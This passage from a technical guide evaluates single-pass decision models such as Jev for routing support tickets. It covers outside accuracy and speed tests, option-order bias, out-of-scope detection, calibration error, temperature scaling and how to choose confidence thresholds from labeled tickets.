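Adding "none of these" as a fifth option to the softmax would also work, but less well on long lists. If "none" and all the teams have the same score, "none" gets a probability of 20% with four teams and 1.3% with 77. In Jeva, extra options with low scores don't affect $\rho$, unless they change the scores through step 3.

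During training, an example with no correct option teaches the model only about $\rho$, so the model isn't trained to rank four wrong teams. The projections and decision layers have 13.4 million parameters, compared with 4,100 in a linear head, and the training stages use more than a million examples in total, counting repeats. A support desk would therefore want to start from a model someone else has trained.

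Picking the option with the highest probability can return "none" for a ticket that probably belongs to one of the teams. Suppose the model gives a 60% chance that some team fits but rates all four equally. Each team then gets 15% and "none" gets 40%. It is safer to compare $\rho$ with a threshold first, and to send the ticket to a person when a team probably fits but no single team stands out.

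## Testing single-pass classifiers: accuracy, option order and confidence

Several of the studies above used Jev for comparison. TypeSafe AI released it in September 2026 as a model that makes decisions inside software and never writes text. A support desk with no labeled tickets could send it the `team` question right away, so it matters whether the company's claims are true.

### What TypeSafe promises

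A Jev request contains a text and one or more questions about it. Each question asks for a choice among up to 255 options, a position on an ordered scale, or the probability that the answer is yes. The ticket's `team` field can be a choice question and `urgent` a yes-or-no question. `refund_amount` fits none of the three types because Jev can't write a number.

In *Introducing System One Models and Jev*, TypeSafe's founder, Almeida (2026), promises answers in 70 to 500 milliseconds and says this is 40 to 200 times faster than frontier models on suitable tasks. Almeida also promises calibrated probabilities and no type errors, and says Jev "can't hallucinate". The price is 4.2 cents per million input tokens, with no charge for output.

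The claim about type errors is easy to believe because Jev can return only the options in the request, just as a classification head can return only its own labels. The claim about hallucination restates this guarantee in stronger words. Goedecke (2026), in *Jev means structured output is interesting again*, calls the hallucination claim "a semantic dodge" because Jev can still answer that the sky is red if red is an option. Similarly, `technical` is a valid option for the double-billing ticket but the wrong answer.

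Goedecke also doubts that the speed requires a new kind of model. A program can write the start of the JSON answer and let an ordinary model produce one token, restricted to the allowed choices. This is roughly the letter readout, and Goedecke expects it to deliver most of Jev's speed and consistency. He also complains that TypeSafe compared Jev only with models that had to write a whole JSON object.

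*Typed Decision Models* (2026), an audit of the early evidence, found that TypeSafe has not published Jev's architecture, its training data or any results on public benchmarks. The company's own evaluations compare Jev with the average answer of two frontier models. Independent evidence therefore has to come from people who sent Jev their own questions.

### Speed in outside tests

Dai and colleagues sent Jev 353 partial conversations and asked whether the speaker had finished. Jev's response times were near the top of the promised range, with a median of 0.55 seconds and a P95 of 0.69. Their own system, Koa-decision, had a median of 0.53 seconds and a P95 of 0.63, while the frontier models' medians ranged from 0.98 to 2.88 seconds. Jev got 93.2% right and the two Koa-decision versions got 94.3% and 96.9%, but the gap between Jev and the less accurate version is only four conversations.

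Jevals' *What is Jev?* (2026), an independent guide, reports median times of 0.44 to 0.48 seconds for Jev and 0.53 to 2.21 seconds for six language models. By those figures, Jev is at most about five times faster, not 40. One example in the guide is a ticket about failed payouts, with the same four teams as the support desk here. Jev answered four questions about it in 0.45 seconds and gave `billing` a score of 0.97. Gemini 3.8 Flash took 1.38 seconds to write the same answers as text.

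Most of Jev's half second is probably network and request handling. *Bongard* (Ding, Jin and Ji, 2026) describes an open single-pass model with 7.5 billion parameters that answers short requests in a median of 36 ms on one GPU. A desk that needs very fast answers would gain more from running a model on its own hardware than from switching between hosted ones. The paper also cites a test in a working service, in which Jev cut median decision time by 16% to 27% and fees per correct result by about 70%. For many users, the lower cost may matter more than the time saved.

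### Accuracy

In *Evaluating and Benchmarking the System One Model Jev*, Deußer, Ramamurthy and colleagues (2026) ran the largest outside test of Jev. They sent it 346,009 requests from 37 public datasets for $9.15 in total, using one fixed template per dataset and no examples in the prompt. They also sent the same requests to two open models, Qwen3.8-27B and the much smaller Gemma-4-E4B, and read the answers from the logits of the option codes. This comes close to the comparison Goedecke asked for.

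Jev did very well on simple judgments about short English texts, with 96.5% accuracy on movie reviews and 98.8% on school science questions. It chose the right one of 151 options for 89.5% of customer requests, and scored 79.7% on Banking77, a test of sorting messages to a bank into 77 closely related intents. It was weak on texts that need close reading or several steps, scoring 35.0% on short mystery stories.

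Jev beat Qwen on 27 of the 37 datasets, lost on nine and tied on one. Only 11 of Jev's leads were clearly larger than chance would explain, and none of Qwen's were. So an ordinary open model restricted to one token comes close to Jev on many tasks, but Jev is clearly ahead on some, such as by 15 points on working out what a pronoun refers to. Gemma was behind on every dataset, so the size and quality of the underlying model matter at least as much as the single-token method.

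Jev's results on MMLU, a widely used set of exam questions, make scores on famous benchmarks harder to trust. Jev got 94.3% of the calculation-heavy questions right and 91.3% of the others, although TypeSafe lists arithmetic as a weakness and both open models did much worse on the calculations than on the rest. Moving the options to different letters didn't change Jev's score, and hiding the question cut it to 31.5%, so Jev had not simply memorized letters or sets of options. It may have memorized whole questions with their answers. Deußer and colleagues consider training on MMLU questions the most plausible explanation, but only TypeSafe could confirm it.

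Accuracy also varies widely by language. On a reading test in 122 language varieties, Jev scored 97.2% in English and 37.4% in Nigerian Fulfulde, with a median of 91.1% across all varieties. A desk with customers in several countries should test each language separately.

### Harder questions and small tests

JevBench is a public benchmark for models of this kind. Its operator has published 231 questions, 111 of them labeled hard, and keeps the rest private. Jev answered 81 of the hard questions correctly (73.0%). Weng and colleagues report 88 (79.3%) for a letter readout on a 35B model. DeepSeek Flash and GPT-5.6 Luna, which generate their answers as text, each answered 107 correctly (96.4%).

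A gap of 19 to 26 questions is far too large to be chance. It suggests that many of these questions need steps that a model can't complete in a single pass, but the generating models are also different and probably stronger, which probably explains part of the gap. The test by Yang and colleagues described earlier is cleaner evidence that the extra steps help, because the same model did far better on questions with several relevant entries once it could write out its reasoning. Goedecke expects models like Jev to stay at about the level of language models that don't reason. That matters little for `team`, but it would matter for a question like "Is this customer still owed a refund?" at the end of a long thread.

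The seven-question gap between Jev and Weng and colleagues' new model could be due to chance. Each system's score on 111 questions has a standard error of about four percentage points. Comparing the two question by question is more precise, because the questions that both get right or both get wrong cancel out. Suppose they disagreed on 15 questions, and the new model was right on 11 of those and Jev on four. If the systems were equally good, a split at least that uneven would occur about 12% of the time, as it would with 15 coin tosses. Weng and colleagues report a p-value of 0.12, which matches this example. At the same rate of disagreement, a test would need roughly 260 questions to have an 80% chance of detecting a gap of this size.

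Differences in training add more noise to the scores. Weng and colleagues' 2B models, trained on nearly the same data with somewhat different settings, scored from 61.3% to 73.0% on the hard questions. They treat gaps of less than about ten points between models of this kind as unresolved. They had also seen the public questions while developing the 35B model, so its 79.3% is probably a little high. An unmodified 27B model on the same leaderboard scored 75.7%, above Jev. These results don't show which of the close systems is best, and a buyer would learn more by testing them on a few hundred of their own tickets.

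### Changing the order of the options

Most single-pass classifiers read the options as one text from start to finish, so position can affect the scores, even though the best team for a ticket is the same whether the program lists `billing` first or last. Li and Wang tested this on 600 multiple-choice decisions. They presented the options for each decision in their original order, in reverse and in up to three random orders, and counted a flip if any order changed the decision.

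| System | Decisions that flipped | Right in every order |
|---|---|---|
| Jeva, their own model | 0% | 76.7% |
| Jev | 17.0% | 66.7% |
| kev, 4B | 17.5% | 55.5% |
| SemIf, 4B | 32.3% | 50.3% |
| Qwen3.5-4B, untuned | 84.5% | 14.2% |

Jeva's flip rate is zero because its design ignores the order of the options. The last two rows are more surprising. SemIf is also an unmodified Qwen3.5-4B, but it uses the structured JSON prompt shown earlier. The untuned model's high flip rate therefore seems to come largely from the test's prompt, and a team could avoid much of it without training.

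Accuracy alone doesn't show whether a classifier's answers depend on the order of the options. Song, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Jev-Style System One Models*, gave two versions of Jev 1,700 graduate-level and legal questions with the options in eight orders. Jev was right about half the time, and its accuracy varied by only about 1.5 percentage points between orders. When they reversed the options for the newer version, 113 right answers became wrong and 120 wrong answers became right, so the score rose by seven questions. Another 176 answers changed from one wrong option to another.

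Over all eight orders, Jev lost 27% to 28% of the answers it had originally got right. Eight identical requests in the original order lost about 9%, so some of the loss is ordinary randomness and the rest comes from the order. These questions are much harder than ticket routing, and the loss was 54% on the hardest ones. Answers also changed far more often on questions with 32 options than on questions with four, although the two groups contained different questions.

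Writing the answer as text doesn't reliably solve this. With a small amount of reasoning, four language models lost between 11% and 24% of their original successes, a smaller share than Jev did. Two others lost 36% and 48%.

Always listing the teams in the same order hides the model's order bias but doesn't remove it. Suppose a customer reports that the app crashed during a payment, and the content alone favors `billing` over `technical` by 55% to 45%. The model also favors the first option, so it gives `billing` 67% when it is listed first and 43% when it is second. If the program always lists `technical` first, every ticket like this one goes to the engineers.

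Averaging over option orders removes most of this bias. The mean of 67% and 43% is 55%, which estimates the model's preference without the bias. With $K$ options there are $K!$ orders, so averaging over all of them takes 24 passes for four teams and 40,320 for eight. Using only the $K$ cyclic shifts, in which the first option moves to the end each time, takes four passes for four teams and still puts each option in every position once.

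The average over cyclic shifts still depends on the starting order, because shifting never changes which option follows which. *Consider, Then Choose* (2026) avoids this by first having the model score each option alone, which involves no order. It then ranks the options by score, keeps the top few, and averages the model's choices over the cyclic shifts of that short list. With 77 intents and a short list of four, the final choice takes four passes instead of 77, after 77 short judgments of single options.

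Averaging can't supply knowledge that the model lacks. Song and colleagues found that taking the most common answer over eight orders brought Jev only modest gains, and that even unanimous answers were often wrong. On about a fifth of the legal questions, Jev's answer changed with the order and was wrong every time. It makes sense for the support desk to use reordering as a test first, by sending a few hundred tickets in two orders and paying for averaging only if many of them change teams.

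### When none of the options fits

As with the earlier question about job openings, a softmax can give a high probability to a team that fits poorly if the others fit worse, and a confidence threshold won't prevent this. Jevals therefore advises adding an "other" option to every such question.

Adding an "out of scope" option works fairly well. Deußer and colleagues included one in their template for the dataset with 151 options, which contains requests that match no intent. Jev caught 77.6% of those requests, and 94.1% of the requests it labeled out of scope were labeled correctly. Without that option, it would have assigned every out-of-scope request to a wrong intent.

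Li and Wang tested other systems on 3,080 banking messages with 16 candidate intents each, and removed the right intent from the list for 588 of them. They scored each system with AUROC, the chance that a random message whose right intent is missing from the list gets a higher "none" score than a random message whose right intent is on it. Guessing gives an AUROC of 50%.

| System | AUROC for "none of these" |
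|---|---|
| Jeva | 98.7% |
| kev | 93.6% |
| InternDecision-4B | 84.3% |
| JevK5 | 79.4% |

JevK5 had an explicit "None" option. The next two systems answered a separate yes-or-no question about whether any option fits, and Jeva estimates this with a part of the network trained for this. The systems differ in many other ways, so the table is weak evidence about which method is best, but it shows that adding "None" can work poorly on some models.

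When few messages lack a right answer, even a good detector can raise mostly false alarms. At one setting, Jeva found 93.9% of the messages with no right answer and wrongly flagged 5.0% of the others. At those rates, if 200 of a desk's 10,000 daily tickets fit no team, the desk would catch about 188 of them but also flag about 490 ordinary tickets. A stricter setting would flag fewer tickets but miss more of those that fit no team.

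### What calibration means

A program that acts on probabilities needs them to be honest. If a model gives 0.8 to each of 100 answers, about 80 of them should be right. The usual measure of this is expected calibration error, or ECE. It sorts the answers into bins by stated probability, measures the gap between average probability and accuracy in each bin, and averages the gaps, with larger bins counting for more:

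$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{b} \frac{n_b}{N} \, \left| \text{acc}_b - \text{conf}_b \right|$$

Here $N$ is the number of answers, $n_b$ is the number in bin $b$, $\text{acc}_b$ is the share of them that are right, and $\text{conf}_b$ is their average stated probability. Take 100 invented tickets:

| Stated probability | Tickets | Average stated | Right | Gap | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 to 1.0 | 60 | 96% | 57 (95%) | 1 point | 0.006 |
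| 0.7 to 0.9 | 25 | 80% | 18 (72%) | 8 points | 0.020 |
| Below 0.7 | 15 | 60% | 6 (40%) | 20 points | 0.030 |

The ECE is 0.056, but this is an average, and the model is badly overconfident on its least certain tickets. ECE also doesn't measure whether the probabilities distinguish easy tickets from hard ones. If 60% of all tickets belong to `billing`, a model that always answers "billing, 0.6" has an ECE of zero. Small samples make ECE noisy. For one of Weng and colleagues' models, 111 questions gave an ECE of 0.120, with a 95% interval from 0.079 to 0.208.

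Jev's probabilities for multiple-choice questions were good on average. Deußer and colleagues measured an ECE of 0.028 over 279,925 answers on 22 datasets. ECE on individual datasets ranged from 0.003 to 0.279 and was generally worst where accuracy was lowest. The highest figure came from a set of short messages labeled by emotion, where Jev was right only 58.5% of the time. Jev was overconfident on 20 of the 22 datasets. Across all the datasets where the researchers could measure ECE, Qwen3.8-27B averaged 0.075 and Jev 0.074, so special training for calibration doesn't seem to be necessary for decent probabilities. But Gemma averaged 0.184, so decent probabilities aren't automatic either.

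*OmniDecisionBench* (2026), which tests decisions on images as well as text, reports that the newer Jev 1.14 has an average ECE of 0.045 and an average accuracy of 80.1% over 42 datasets.

Yes-or-no questions gave different results. With one question per request, Jev's probabilities of "yes" were a little too low. On a set of attempts to hijack a model's instructions, it caught only half of them at a cutoff of 0.5, although it ranked them almost perfectly above the harmless messages. With many questions about rare labels in the same request, the probabilities were too high, averaging 0.21 when only 4% of the answers were yes. The desk should therefore use data to choose the cutoff for a field like `urgent`, rather than defaulting to 0.5.

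### Why calibration doesn't travel

Molas (2026) argues in *Jev can't be calibrated* that no vendor can promise calibration for every customer. Jev gives a text the same probability whoever sends it, but the share of such texts that belong to a label differs between companies.

Suppose half of one company's tickets are urgent, and a certain kind of message is urgent there 70% of the time. Such messages must then be 2.33 times as common among urgent tickets as among the others. If the same ratio holds at another company where only 5% of tickets are urgent, the odds that such a message is urgent are 2.33 to 19, a probability of about 11%. A model that returns 0.7 for this message is calibrated at the first company and far off at the second.

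The argument is right in principle, and it rules out a general guarantee. Still, the error is often small in practice. Jev's ECE was 0.03 or less on half of Deußer and colleagues' multiple-choice datasets without any adjustment, though nobody can know in advance whether it will be that low on a new task.

Islam (2026) tested a case close to the support desk's in *Jev calibration, tested on 1,232 banking support messages*. Jev sorted messages from Banking77 into the dataset's 77 intents for about nine cents. Its answers were right 97.5% of the time when it assigned them a probability of 1.0, and 44% of the time when it assigned 0.6 to 0.7.

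One fitted number repaired part of this. Islam used temperature scaling, which applies the temperature setting from sampling to the finished probabilities:

$$p'_i = \frac{p_i^{1/T}}{\sum_j p_j^{1/T}}$$

A $T$ above 1 makes the model less confident. With $T = 1.5$, for example, a split of 0.90 and 0.10 becomes 0.81 and 0.19. The top option never changes, so accuracy stays the same. To fit $T$, a program tries different values and keeps the one that gives the highest probability to the right answers in a labeled sample. Islam cut the calibration error by a third with only 50 labeled messages.

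Temperature scaling doesn't always help. For Weng and colleagues' two larger models, the best $T$ was below 1, and applying it worsened calibration on the hard questions. A desk that fits a temperature should test it on tickets it didn't use for fitting.

### Acting only above a threshold

A program can use the classifier's probabilities to automate the easy tickets. It acts on every answer whose probability is above a chosen threshold and sends the other tickets to a person or to a slower model that can reason. The results to measure are coverage, the share of tickets the program handles, and the error rate among those tickets.

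Weng and colleagues' 35B model gave its answer a probability of at least 0.9 on 42.3% of 7,371 questions, and 1.9% of those answers were wrong. If a support desk's 10,000 daily tickets were like those questions, a program that used only answers at or above 0.9 would route 4,230 tickets with about 80 mistakes, and people would sort the other 5,770.

Deußer and colleagues measured Jev's accuracy on the half of each dataset where it was most confident. Compared with the full dataset, accuracy rose from 79.7% to 96.3% on Banking77 and from 58.5% to 73.3% on the emotion labels. A confidence threshold is therefore very useful for banking intents, but on the emotion labels more than a quarter of the answers in the confident half were still wrong. Qwen reached 94.5% on the half of Banking77 where it was most confident, so confidence-based routing doesn't depend on Jev.

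These figures get worse on unfamiliar data. Up to 31% of the 7,371 questions came from the same templates as Weng and colleagues' training data. Their 2B model was confident on 27.0% of the full set and wrong on 4.2% of those. At the same threshold on four outside test suites, it was confident on 19.1% and wrong on 7.7% of those. A desk that copies a threshold of 0.9 from a paper can't know which result it will get.

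### Setting a threshold from labeled tickets

The desk can measure its own error rate instead. It draws 1,000 recent tickets at random, including the odd ones, and a person labels each without seeing the model's answer. The program then runs the classifier on them with the same option order, wording and model version as in production. It sorts the answers by probability and counts the mistakes above each candidate threshold. The result might look like this, with invented numbers:

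| Threshold | Tickets above it | Wrong | Error rate | Could be as high as |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 450 | 3 | 0.7% | 1.7% |
| 0.95 | 600 | 9 | 1.5% | 2.6% |
| 0.90 | 700 | 18 | 2.6% | 3.8% |
| 0.80 | 820 | 41 | 5.0% | 6.4% |

The last column gives a 95% upper limit on the error rate, to allow for chance in the sample. If the desk can accept an error rate of 2%, 0.99 is the safe threshold. At 0.95 the measured error rate is 1.5%, but the true rate could easily be above 2%. More labeled tickets would narrow the range and might justify the lower threshold, which would save people from sorting another 15% of the tickets.

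The acceptable error rate depends on how much harm a mistake does. If a person needs 30 seconds to sort a ticket, and a ticket in the wrong queue wastes ten minutes, automatic routing saves time when the chance of a mistake is below 30/600, or 5%. That limit applies to each ticket, so the desk should set the confidence threshold where the tickets just above it are wrong 5% of the time. In the table, nine of the 100 tickets between 0.90 and 0.95 are wrong, so people should sort those, even though the error rate for all tickets above 0.90 is only 2.6%. Six of the 150 tickets between 0.95 and 0.99 are wrong, or 4%, so automating them saves a little time. A wrong refund does far more harm than a wrong queue, so a question about money needs a stricter limit.

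Yes-or-no questions each need their own cutoff. Deußer and colleagues used 1,000 labeled examples per dataset to choose cutoffs for questions about unfair clauses in online terms of service. This raised Jev's F1 score, which combines missed cases and false alarms, from 0.50 to 0.75. For questions about attempts to get around a chatbot's rules, the best cutoff was 0.85 instead of 0.5. Tuning changed nothing on German contract clauses because the model couldn't separate valid clauses from void ones. Tuned cutoffs can also fit the sample too closely. Qwen's score on one of the questions fell slightly with the tuned value, so a second labeled sample is a useful check.

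The sample used to set the threshold can go out of date, because a new product, an outage or a price rise changes which tickets arrive, and a new version of a hosted model can change the probabilities. The desk should pin the model version where the provider allows it, and have a person check a random sample of the automatically routed tickets every week. With 100 checked tickets a week and a true error rate of 2%, the person should find about two mistakes. Six or more would happen by chance less than 2% of the time, so a week like that is a good reason to raise the threshold and label a new sample.
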